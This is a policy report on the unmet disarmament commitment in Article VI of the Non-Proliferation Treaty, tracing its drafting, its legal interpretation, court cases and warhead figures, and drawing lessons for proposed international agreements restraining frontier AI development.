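# Unmet Nuclear Disarmament Promises Under Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a Warning for AI Agreements

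## The nuclear bargain and the AI bargains compared with it

Nearly every country has renounced nuclear weapons under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in 1970. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) puts the number of parties at 191, including North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. Five members (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) are "nuclear-weapon states" under the treaty and kept their arsenals. The rest are non-nuclear-weapon states, which gave up the option of having such weapons and agreed to inspections. In Article VI, every party, including the five, promised to negotiate towards nuclear disarmament. More than half a century later, all five still have nuclear weapons, and many of the other members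 regard the promise as broken.

Similar deals are now under discussion for artificial intelligence. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, make the most capable systems, known as frontier AI. Some of their leaders and researchers want governments and rivals to impose restraint on the whole field (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to help "pace" the industry (Hajdari, *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, 2026). For such restraint to hold worldwide, countries that do not yet have frontier AI will also have to accept limits on it. They will want something in return, which those who already have it may only promise for later. In this report, "AI bargain" means an agreement of this kind.

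Some proposals for AI agreements already use the NPT as a template. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the treaty's export rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty text with commentary, cites the NPT's Article I as precedent for its own opening article. Both borrow from the treaty's restrictions. Anyone who does so also has to decide what to do about the commitments made in return, including the Article VI commitment to pursue disarmament negotiations.

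### The exchange, article by article

The treaty has eleven articles and runs to a few pages. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes the text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Under Article I, each nuclear-weapon state undertakes not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make them. Under Article II, each non-nuclear-weapon state undertakes not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them. Both articles also cover "other nuclear explosive devices", so a government cannot get around them by describing a bomb as a tool for digging canals.

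To check compliance, Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept "safeguards", a system of accounting and inspection run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. Every party also agrees not to export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material is under those safeguards.

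Article IV affirms the parties' right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination" and commits them to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Parties able to do so are also to help develop nuclear energy further, with regard for the needs of poorer regions. Article V, a relic of the 1960s, covers nuclear explosions for civil purposes such as excavation. It is of interest now mainly because the drafters set terms for the price, which was to be as low as possible and exclude any charge for research and development.

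Article VI is a single sentence in which each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race and achieve nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament, which would include conventional forces. On its face, it requires the parties to negotiate. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, calls it "a mandate with no timeline" in the magazine Asterisk. The three years of bargaining that produced the treaty are much of the reason it took that form.

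Article VIII covers amendments and reviews. An amendment needs a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA's governing board, so any one of the five can block it. The treaty required a first review conference five years after it came into force, and a majority of parties can call further ones at five-year intervals. By custom rather than treaty requirement, these conferences adopt their results by consensus. The May 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed result.

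Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China, which first tested in 1964, was the last country to qualify, and no other can. India, Pakistan and Israel have nuclear weapons but never joined the treaty. They could join only as non-nuclear-weapon states, which would require them to disarm first.

Article X lets a party leave the treaty on three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The notice must state what those events are. North Korea is the only party to have used the clause, and many other parties do not accept that it validly left (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Article X also called for a conference 25 years after the treaty came into force to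 decide by majority whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. In 1995 the parties chose to continue it indefinitely.

### Who performs first

Laid side by side, the main undertakings differ most in when they fall due and in who checks them.

| Undertaking | Who owes it | When it falls due | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to pass on nuclear weapons (Article I) | Nuclear-weapon states | On joining | No inspectorate |
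| Not to acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) | Non-nuclear-weapon states | On joining | IAEA inspectors |
| To conclude an inspection agreement (Article III) | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Talks begin within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, or on joining for later members; agreement in force within 18 months of the start of talks | IAEA |
| To share peaceful technology (Article IV) | All parties, in practice those that have it | No date | No inspectorate |
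| To negotiate on disarmament (Article VI) | All parties, in practice chiefly the five | "At an early date" for the end of the arms race; no date for disarmament | No inspectorate |

The drafters were able to set precise deadlines, since they wrote two into Article III, but they set none in Article VI.

The non-nuclear side's performance is also heavily documented. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 sites. At the end of that year, four of the 188 states without nuclear weapons still had no full inspection agreement in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. South Sudan has never joined the NPT, but the other three, Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia, passed the 18-month limit decades ago.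 However, 137 of the 188 had gone beyond what the treaty requires and accepted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The IAEA cannot punish anyone itself. It reports suspected violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains. The council's five permanent members, each with a veto, are the five nuclear-weapon states.

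No comparable inspectorate can tell a Brazilian or Indonesian official whether the five nuclear-weapon states are keeping Article VI. The five voluntarily let the IAEA into some civilian sites, and Washington and Moscow spent years inspecting each other's missiles under the START arms-reduction treaties, but those missile inspectors answered to the other nuclear power. The commission that handled disputes under the first START treaty met in confidence, according to Wasil and colleagues, and the last American-Russian arms control agreement has expired. At a preparatory meeting in 2024, UNODA recorded "growing frustration" among non-nuclear-weapon states over the lack of progress, and the transparency of the five was still a central concern.

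The NPT is a useful case because the two sides perform at different times. The non-nuclear states renounced nuclear weapons when they joined and must keep to that under inspection, while the nuclear states promised to act on disarmament later. When that time comes, the non-nuclear states need either a partner that still wants to keep its promise or leverage, meaning something they can withhold or impose if it does not. If they have neither, they face what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which everyone can see from the start that the promising party will have no reason to keep its word when the time comes.

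How one-sided the exchange is depends on what one counts as a return for giving up nuclear weapons. The non-nuclear-weapon states also made their promise to each other, so Brazil benefits from Argentina's renunciation from the first day, whatever the United States does. Robichaud points out in Asterisk that many governments also had alliance guarantees to make up for not having a bomb, and sees stopping the spread of weapons as the treaty's central purpose, with its other parts built around that. Even so, people who want the treaty to survive still describe it as an exchange. *Three Strikes*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, calls it a "grand bargain" in which states forgo the weapons in return for peaceful technology and a commitment to disarm. The United Nations reported that its disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the nuclear-weapon states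 in May 2026 that they were wrong to expect others to keep their side of the bargain regardless. Failure to fulfil Article VI can matter even if disarmament was only part of what the non-nuclear-weapon states were to get in return.

### The charge of ladder-pulling

Ladder-pulling means that those ahead in a technology restrict those behind and call it safety. In AI, the charge is that a few American companies, or the United States and China together, faced no limits on their way to the frontier and would now impose limits that mainly stop others from reaching it.

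Several critics have objected that limits on AI would preserve the lead of those already ahead. When the AI company Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that the leading laboratories slow down or pause together, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) argued that the immediate effect would be to raise the barriers for newcomers and prolong Anthropic's advantage. Its evidence on motive is circumstantial, relying on Anthropic's having filed for a stock market listing three days earlier, and Fudan is in the country with the most to lose from an American lead. The argument about effect is harder to dismiss, because a limit can be entirely justified on safety grounds and still keep the leaders ahead. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) made a related complaint, that an American plan to ration advanced chips by country, since abandoned,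 would split the world into AI "haves" and "have nots". India, which refused to join the NPT, has raised a similar concern. Its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, warned against new divides of this sort at a meeting of developing countries in New York in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026).

### Three promises an incumbent can make

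An incumbent is a state or company that already has the restricted technology when the restriction begins. When incumbents are accused of denying others what they already have, the natural answer is a promise, and they can make three quite different ones.

An incumbent's promise to limit itself later is the true counterpart of Article VI, because the incumbent would have to give up something it has or could otherwise build. Anthropic's pause proposal came close to such a promise, but only on the condition that laboratories in several countries stopped together and each could verify that the others had stopped. A Fudan University paper objects that the company offered only a vague willingness to take part. The conditions are reasonable, since a laboratory that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful one. But they also create a problem familiar from Article VI, under which each party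 owes negotiations with the others and can always cite another's refusal.

An incumbent can also promise to lift the limits on others later. Finke describes a hypothetical treaty that caps the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system and raises the cap once the signatories meet a "relaxation condition." Finke looked for precedents among earlier arms control and environmental agreements, including the NPT, and found none that set specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. The NPT specifies no event or finding that would loosen Article II, so the nuclear record offers no direct test of this promise. An incumbent under the same cap as everyone else will also want the cap to rise, whereas one that restricts only other countries, as the United States has done with chip exports since 2022, keeps its advantage for as long as the restriction lasts.

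The remaining promise is benefit sharing, which means giving other states access to AI systems, computing power, knowledge or income from AI. This is closer to Article IV. Wasil and colleagues found that the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart both attract members by offering help with peaceful applications, and they suggest that an AI agreement could do the same. Benefit sharing can start immediately, and outsiders can count it. Hajdari reports that in July 2026 President Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries over five years. Outsiders can check that number in 2031, whereas Article IV never provided a number to check. However, the pledge amounts to only 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world, and the training does not include computing power.

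Access is also easy to withdraw. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all non-US nationals from two of its models, then restored access at the end of the month. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay in Pakistan's Express Tribune, describes the episode as part of an old pattern. It compares current American offers to Atoms for Peace, the civilian nuclear aid programme that President Eisenhower announced in 1953, which the essay says "leased" expertise and never really shared it.

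An incumbent can keep its promise to share technology while breaking its promise to limit itself. A nuclear-weapon state can supply a reactor under Article IV without retiring a warhead, and an AI incumbent can give other governments generous access to its models without accepting any limits on its own AI.

### What the comparison assumes

The comparison is about the credibility of promises and does not assume that AI resembles a bomb. The two differ in several respects, including that AI has civilian uses almost everywhere. Inspectors also know which nuclear activities are dangerous, whereas Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, saw no consensus on which AI activities are unsafe. Robichaud added that separating military from peaceful uses would not settle this, because a civilian system could also be dangerous.

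Some differences between nuclear and AI agreements affect how easily promises can be verified. Researchers at Fudan University think an AI pause would be much harder to verify than nuclear arms control, because companies can train models out of sight in private data centres and outsiders can hardly detect a better algorithm. Robichaud is more hopeful about the hardware, since the large computer clusters that training requires can be located, though it is hard to tell what they are being used for. Both views can be right, in which case a promise about computing power would be easier to check than a promise about research.

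The nuclear and AI bargains also differ in pace. The non-nuclear-weapon states have waited for disarmament since 1970, while Finke estimates the American lead over China in AI at around seven months. If an incumbent promises to share today's best system in five years, that system may be obsolete by the time it is shared, even if the incumbent keeps its promise exactly.

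## How Article VI came to promise negotiations without a deadline

The demand for disarmament behind Article VI predates the first joint draft of the treaty. On 19 November 1965, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 2028, *Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1966), which set five principles for a future treaty. One was an "acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. Another was that the treaty should be a step towards disarmament, particularly nuclear disarmament. The resolution did not define an acceptable balance, which helps explain why no state voted against it.

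The treaty was drafted in Geneva, in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament. Robert Lambert's once-secret history of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency under President Johnson describes how the committee worked. Five members belonged to NATO and five to the Warsaw Pact. The other eight were Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). Diplomats called these eight "non-aligned", meaning only that they belonged to neither alliance. Brazil, Mexico and Sweden never joined the Non-Aligned Movement, the much larger group of mostly developing states that now negotiates as a bloc. The American and Soviet delegates chaired the committee jointly and settled most of the text between themselves. France boycotted the committee and China was not a member, so two of the five nuclear-weapon states took no part in writing Article VI.

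In 1966 the eight argued that a balance of obligations required some progress on disarmament alongside the treaty. They were most interested in three measures: an end to the production of uranium and plutonium for bombs, a freeze on long-range missiles and bombers, and a ban on all nuclear tests, including the underground tests that a 1963 treaty still allowed. The United States had been promoting all three for two years but did not want to tie them to the non-proliferation treaty. The Soviet Union had no interest in the first two. By the autumn of 1967 the American military chiefs and the Atomic Energy Commission also opposed a full test ban.

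India's delegate, V. C. Trivedi, wanted a treaty that stopped everyone from making nuclear weapons, including the countries that already had them, and obliged those countries to negotiate reductions. Sweden's Alva Myrdal wanted the treaty combined with a test ban and an end to the production of bomb material, but saw little chance of getting all three.

On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical drafts of the treaty. The article on inspections was blank because the two had not agreed on one, according to *Disarmament and Related Matters*, a chapter of the United Nations yearbook for 1967. The drafts had no article on disarmament. Their preamble declared an intention to end the nuclear arms race "at the earliest possible date", but a preamble states purposes and creates no duties of its own.

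### Mexico's article and what the superpowers did to it

Mexico's delegate, Jorge Castañeda, proposed a disarmament article on 19 September 1967. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-First Meeting* (1967), he said that insisting on specific disarmament measures would amount to opposing any treaty. He said the nuclear powers could not promise to conclude agreements with one another, but they could promise to negotiate in good faith. He called this an "imperfect obligation" because no sanctions would back it, but considered it more than a statement of intention.

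Under Mexico's text, each nuclear-weapon state would pursue negotiations "with all speed and perseverance" on a list of named goals. The American delegate, Adrian Fisher, spoke next and explained why the United States had just decided to build a limited missile defence. The non-aligned delegations reacted badly. A Mexican delegate told the Americans that they now expected the nuclear powers to go on arming while the treaty restricted everyone else.

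Other governments asked for more than Mexico did, but Mexico's proposals were the ones the superpowers could work with. Burma wanted the treaty to list the steps, up to the destruction of all stockpiles. Brazil wanted the nuclear powers to negotiate a disarmament treaty at the earliest date and pay the savings into a UN fund for developing countries. Romania, the only communist member of the committee to withhold support from the joint draft, wanted "specific measures" as soon as possible. If none had followed within five years, the parties would meet to "decide on the measures to be taken". No other proposal came as close to setting a deadline with a consequence. Lambert's history calls the Brazilian, Burmese, Indian and Swedish proposals "obviously unacceptable" and says the Americans saw little virtue in the Romanian ones.

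*The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) collects the declassified American records of the rewriting of Article VI. With these records and Lambert's history, readers can follow the article from draft to draft.

| Draft | Who must negotiate | How fast | On what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican proposal, 19 September 1967 | Nuclear-weapon states | "With all speed and perseverance" | A test ban, an end to weapons production, the liquidation of stockpiles, the removal of weapons and delivery systems from arsenals, and general and complete disarmament |
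| Soviet redraft, 2 October | Nuclear-weapon states | "With all speed and perseverance" | Agreements on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, and a treaty on general and complete disarmament |
| American redraft, 5 October | All parties | No wording | "Verifiable agreements" on ending the arms race and on disarmament, and general and complete disarmament |
| Joint text, November 1967 | All parties | No wording | "Effective measures" on ending the arms race and on disarmament, and a treaty on general and complete disarmament |
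| Final text, March 1968 | All parties | "At an early date", for the arms race only | As in the joint text, but with "nuclear disarmament" |

The list of measures was dropped first. Fisher told the British, Canadian and Italian delegates that the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on any list. Mexico's list also included the test ban, which the American military opposed. The United States also would not endorse abolishing nuclear weapons before general and complete disarmament. Burr attributes this to NATO's wanting nuclear weapons for as long as Soviet conventional forces were stronger.

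The words about speed were dropped because they could have been used to hold the nuclear powers to account. The American delegation warned Washington that "all speed" could allow other states at a review conference to "charge nuclear powers with failure" to meet their obligations. Secretary of State Dean Rusk suggested telling the Mexicans that the preamble already covered the point.

The Americans wanted to add the word "verifiable," but the Soviets refused. They said it might make the non-nuclear states suspicious, when an important purpose of the article was "to make points" with them. The two sides compromised on "effective measures." Alexei Roshchin, the Soviet co-chairman, had been relaxed about including an article, remarking that "we will be negotiating here for many years" and that it would do no harm to say so in the treaty.

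A U.S. Department of State telegram of November 1967 gives the text that Washington and Moscow had settled on. They formally submitted it on 18 January 1968, once they had agreed on inspections. Three weeks later Myrdal complained that the obligations of the nuclear powers had become "considerably weaker" and proposed adding "at an early date" and inserting "nuclear" before "disarmament". Washington found these changes moderate and accepted them, mainly to win non-aligned support, and Moscow agreed in March. According to a later part of Lambert's history, which the U.S. Department of State released in 2018, West Germany asked that same month for more concrete obligations but did not get them. Latin American governments won some further changes to the treaty in New York that spring, according to *Report of the Representative of Mexico, Ambassador Alfonso García Robles* (García Robles, 1968),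 submitted to the Mexican government, but Article VI stayed as it was.

The critics also got regular review conferences, for which Japan had pressed hardest. A British amendment called for the conferences to examine the purposes in the preamble as well as the articles. The Soviets had resisted it because they doubted that general and complete disarmament would come soon. William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, told Roshchin that many delegations saw the amendment as a possible substitute for a commitment to specific disarmament measures. The drafters had kept such a commitment out of Article VI, which left the issue to the review conferences.

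### The sentence, phrase by phrase

Article VI applies to "Each of the Parties to the Treaty", so the duty to pursue negotiations falls on Ireland and Ghana as well as on the United States. Mexico's draft placed that duty only on the nuclear-weapon states. The change made it easier for a nuclear power to describe disarmament as every country's responsibility.

The phrase "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith" creates a legal duty, which the preamble of the August 1967 draft did not do. "Effective measures" is looser than "agreements" because a measure need not be a treaty, and one government can take it alone.

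The phrase "at an early date" applies only to the "cessation of the nuclear arms race", so Myrdal's amendment set a vague date for ending the build-up but no date for eliminating the weapons.

The last phrase adds negotiations "on a treaty on general and complete disarmament under strict and effective international control". If this is a condition for nuclear disarmament rather than a separate item, nuclear disarmament could wait for ever for countries to give up most of their conventional forces. Castañeda had complained that the preamble made each nuclear measure conditional in this way. The grammar of Article VI separates the two, which favours the Mexican view, but the preamble still connects them, and governments that want the condition can cite it.

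Article VI specifies no amount, date, verifier, judge or penalty, although the drafters had a model or a proposal for most of these. In his speech, Castañeda described the timetable for inspection agreements in the Latin American treaty banning nuclear weapons, a timetable with the same two deadlines as Article III. The two superpowers could not agree on an adjective in the wording on verification. Switzerland asked for compulsory arbitration of disputes about the treaty's meaning, but the co-chairmen never formally replied.

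On penalties, Romania's five-year check would at least have forced a decision. The Americans had also drafted a clause giving every party an explicit right to leave after the 25-year conference on extending the treaty, but the Soviets struck it out. That left a disappointed party with the ordinary withdrawal clause, under which it would have to argue that broken disarmament promises had put its supreme interests at risk.

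### Whether the duty is to negotiate or to succeed

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, addressed Article VI in an advisory opinion in July 1996. The General Assembly had asked it whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges split evenly on the central point, and the president's casting vote decided it. They also found, unanimously, that states have an obligation to pursue and "bring to a conclusion" negotiations on nuclear disarmament. The court reasoned that Article VI requires states not just to negotiate but to achieve a precise result, nuclear disarmament in all its aspects. An advisory opinion is not binding, but lawyers give it considerable weight.

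William Boothby, a former senior legal officer in the Royal Air Force, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Part II* (2026) that some lawyers may see a problem with a duty both to negotiate and to reach a specified outcome. No state can reach an agreement alone, so if Russia refuses every offer, it is hard to say that the United States has broken a promise to reach an agreement.

Christopher Ford, then the American special representative for nuclear non-proliferation, set out the narrow reading at length in *Debating Disarmament*, a 2007 article. On Ford's account, the text requires parties to pursue negotiations in good faith but not to conclude them. The drafters had considered concrete disarmament obligations and rejected them. Ford regards the court's added duty to conclude negotiations as a non-binding aside on a question the General Assembly had not asked.

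In *Interpreting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2011), Daniel Joyner, an American professor of international law, reads the treaty more broadly, as a contract in which non-proliferation, peaceful energy and disarmament carry equal legal weight. He argues that the five nuclear-weapon states have wrongly ranked non-proliferation above the other two. On this reading, disarmament is a legal obligation that the five states have not met.

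The drafting record supports Ford on the narrow question of whether Article VI contains a promise to succeed. The delegate who proposed the article told the committee that the nuclear powers could not make such a promise. International lawyers treat drafting history as secondary to a treaty's text and purpose, so this does not refute the court. But the text also supports Ford, since it commits the parties to "pursue" negotiations.

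Even under the narrow reading, the conduct of the five nuclear-weapon states is open to serious criticism. In a 1969 case about the North Sea seabed, the International Court of Justice held that negotiations must be meaningful, which they are not if a party insists on its own position without considering any change to it. A government that refuses for decades to discuss eliminating its arsenal would struggle to meet that test, whether or not the 1996 opinion was right. Its best defence is that the American-Russian arms treaties came from negotiations on effective measures. That defence is weaker for China, which never took part in such treaties, and it weakens for all five as the treaties lapse.

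The five nuclear-weapon states jointly reaffirmed Article VI in January 2022 and quoted it in full, according to the Lieber Institute piece. The text they quoted commits them to "pursue negotiations" but does not include the duty to conclude them, which the International Court of Justice added in its reading of the article. The treaty's parties also agreed on disarmament steps at their 1995, 2000 and 2010 conferences, but those were political commitments, and lawyers disagree about how much they can add to the treaty's meaning.

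### The Marshall Islands cases

One country, the Marshall Islands, has tried to get a binding ruling. In April 2014 it filed cases at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States, which had exploded 67 nuclear devices in the islands between 1946 and 1958. The court can hear a case only if both sides accept its jurisdiction. Britain, India and Pakistan had already accepted it in general terms. None of the other six agreed to appear, so the cases against them, including those against the United States, Russia, France and China, did not proceed.

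The Marshall Islands argued that Britain had breached Article VI by opposing multilateral disarmament talks and by renewing its nuclear forces. Because India and Pakistan are outside the NPT, it argued in its claims against them that the same duty had become customary law, the unwritten law that binds all states.

On 5 October 2016 the court dismissed all three cases without deciding what Article VI requires. It held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed. A dispute existed, the court said, only if the other government knew, or could not have failed to know, that the Marshall Islands positively opposed its views. The Marshall Islands had relied largely on a speech it gave two months before filing, at a conference in Mexico that Britain did not attend. In the speech, it accused the nuclear-armed states as a group of failing in their legal obligations. The court found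 this too general to show what any one of them had done wrong.

The court dismissed the Indian and Pakistani cases by nine votes to seven. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president, Ronny Abraham of France, cast the deciding vote. The judges from all five nuclear-weapon states voted for dismissal.

In February 2017, Britain made it harder for a claimant to overcome this ground by sending a letter of complaint and filing again. It changed the terms on which it accepts the court's jurisdiction to exclude claims about nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear-weapon states also consent and take part. A separate suit in the American courts failed that July, when an appeals court held that American judges cannot enforce Article VI. By then, almost half a century after the treaty opened for signature, no court had ruled on whether any government was in breach.

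### A price or an aspiration

Much of the later anger over Article VI depends on what one thinks the non-nuclear states were doing in 1968. On one account, given by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, they demanded a commitment to disarm in return for promising not to acquire nuclear weapons.

American records support this up to a point. Takeo Miki, Japan's foreign minister, told Foster in May 1967 that it would be hard to persuade others to join unless the nuclear powers committed to scaling down and eventually disarming. A State Department planning paper, which Burr also reproduces, reported a fear among non-nuclear states "of being frozen indefinitely into second class status". The British and Canadian delegates, both from NATO countries, warned that the treaty would not last long unless disarmament followed. In June 1968 the General Assembly voted 95 to 4, with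 21 abstentions, for a resolution that commended the finished treaty and said effective disarmament measures must follow "as soon as possible".

On the other account, most governments wanted the treaty for their own security and added disarmament as a hope. Robichaud argues in Asterisk that the great majority of states considered nuclear weapons and decided against them. *Selected key documents from UK state papers* notes that the negotiators paid little attention to Article VI compared with later review conferences. Lambert's history gives the same impression, with far more pages on West German access to nuclear weapons and on inspections than on disarmament.

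Mexico's own position fits poorly with the first account. Its Senate had just approved the Latin American treaty, under which Mexico would renounce nuclear weapons whether or not anyone disarmed. Castañeda announced the approval in the same speech that proposed the disarmament article, and he called the joint draft, which had no such article, "on the whole clearly satisfactory". Mexico therefore cannot have been withholding its renunciation to get disarmament commitments from the superpowers. It did have influence, which the Wilson Center's *Mexican Leadership in Addressing Nuclear Risks, 1962-1968* traces to its use of the regional treaty and its mobilising of other Latin American governments. Mexico could offer help in winning votes for the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

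India and Brazil behaved more like states holding out for a better deal. They told the other non-aligned delegations that Mexico's proposals did not go far enough. India never joined the treaty, and Brazil stayed out until 1998. But even they had other reasons. India wanted protection against China, and Brazil wanted to develop nuclear explosives for civil engineering. Brazil also saw the treaty as an affront to its sovereignty, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008).

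The two accounts are probably true of different countries. A government like Mexico's already wanted the treaty and saw disarmament as an improvement to it, while for Japan, which did not ratify until 1976, disarmament was closer to a condition for joining. The superpowers did not need to know which governments held which view, because the same sentence would satisfy both and, as they had written it, required very little of them. Even so, some on the superpowers' side took the promise seriously. Roland Timerbaev, one of the Soviet delegates in Geneva, wrote three decades later that fulfilling the commitment to eliminate nuclear arsenals would be the "most acute issue" at the review conference of 2000.

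## What the nuclear powers have delivered since 1970

When the treaty came into force in March 1970, the world had roughly 38,000 nuclear warheads, nearly all of them American or Soviet. The total peaked at about 70,300 in 1986 and had fallen to about 12,187 by the start of 2026, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a running count from the Federation of American Scientists (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). The superpowers did not end the arms race "at an early date" in any ordinary sense of the phrase, but they have since got rid of more than four fifths of the warheads that existed at the peak.

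### Deployed, stockpiled and retired warheads

Totals for different years are hard to compare because sources count different things. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bomber bases. The military stockpile includes these as well as warheads that the armed forces keep in storage. Retired warheads have left the stockpile but have not yet been dismantled.

The totals for 1986 and 2026 include retired warheads, as does the usual estimate of about 22,600 for 2010. Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*, which appears to exclude them, gives 62,924 for 1985 and 30,114 for 1995. The comparable figure for 2026 is 9,745. The table below combines Atomic Archive's figures for two earlier years with January 2026 estimates from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026).

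| Country | Stockpile, 1975 | Stockpile, 1995 | Stockpile, 2026 | Of which deployed | Retired, in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27,519 | 10,904 | 3,700 | 1,770 | 1,342 |
| Russia (Soviet Union in 1975) | 19,235 | 18,179 | 4,400 | 1,796 | 1,020 |
| Britain | 500 | 234 | 225 | 120 | 0 |
| France | 188 | 500 | 290 | 280 | 80 |
| China | 180 | 234 | 620 | 34 | 0 |
| India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan | 20 | 63 | 510 | 12 | 0 |
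| World | 47,642 | 30,114 | 9,745 | 4,012 | 2,442 |

The United States and Russia account for almost all of the reduction. France and China both have more warheads than they had five years into the treaty, and Britain's stockpile has barely changed since the mid-1990s. Most of the reduction also happened decades ago. About three fifths of the fall in the world stockpile since 1985 had happened by 1995, and between 2015 and 2020 the stockpile shrank by only about 800 warheads.

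The number of warheads available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year running, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). The overall total still falls each year, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they retired earlier. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, expect new warheads to outpace dismantling soon. These figures are estimates, and part of the 2025 increase of about 130 comes from a reassessment of Russian forces.

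### What the American-Russian treaties cut

Washington and Moscow made their first agreements to limit long-range nuclear forces in 1972. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, counts eight such agreements up to New START, signed in 2010. The early ones did little for disarmament. One of the 1972 agreements froze the number of missile launchers but let each side put several warheads on one missile, so arsenals could grow under it.

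Real cuts came with the end of the Cold War. A 1987 treaty eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The first START treaty, in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules, and a 2002 treaty lowered the ceiling on deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. New START lowered it to 1,550 and limited deployed missiles and bombers to 700 (Breaking Defense, 2026). SIPRI's deployed figures are higher than 1,550 because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, regardless of how many weapons were stored at its base.

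These treaties limited what the two countries deployed but did not require either to destroy any warheads. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, point out that the treaties also did not cover warheads in storage or short-range "tactical" weapons. Both governments chose on their own to dismantle very large numbers of warheads, including more than 13,000 by the United States between 1990 and 2013. In 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of tactical weapons through matching announcements, without a treaty or inspections.

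### The end of New START

New START came into force on 5 February 2011 for ten years, and in 2021 the parties used the one five-year extension it allowed. Russia stopped taking part in inspections and data exchanges in 2023. The United States still judged "with high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits in 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*.

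In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied, as Liang (2026) recounts in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026, and Trump said he wanted a better one. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would observe the limits for as long as the United States did. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, said the United States had warheads in storage that it could deploy if the president ordered it.

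The United States and Russia could each expand their deployed arsenals quickly without building new weapons. TWZ's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* lists American options, including loading more warheads onto existing land-based missiles and making dozens of B-52 bombers nuclear-capable again. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that Russia could expand faster than the United States.

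By late September 2026, negotiations on a replacement had still not begun. A Kremlin spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. As the meeting opened, Trump said of nuclear weapons, "It's not an easy thing to do – give them up." The three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

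### New weapons and higher ceilings

China has changed most, going from about 250 warheads in 2013 to about 620 now. The Pentagon has predicted that it will have around 1,000 by 2030. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China already has more intercontinental missile launchers than either Russia or the United States, though they expect its warhead stockpile to remain much smaller than either country's.

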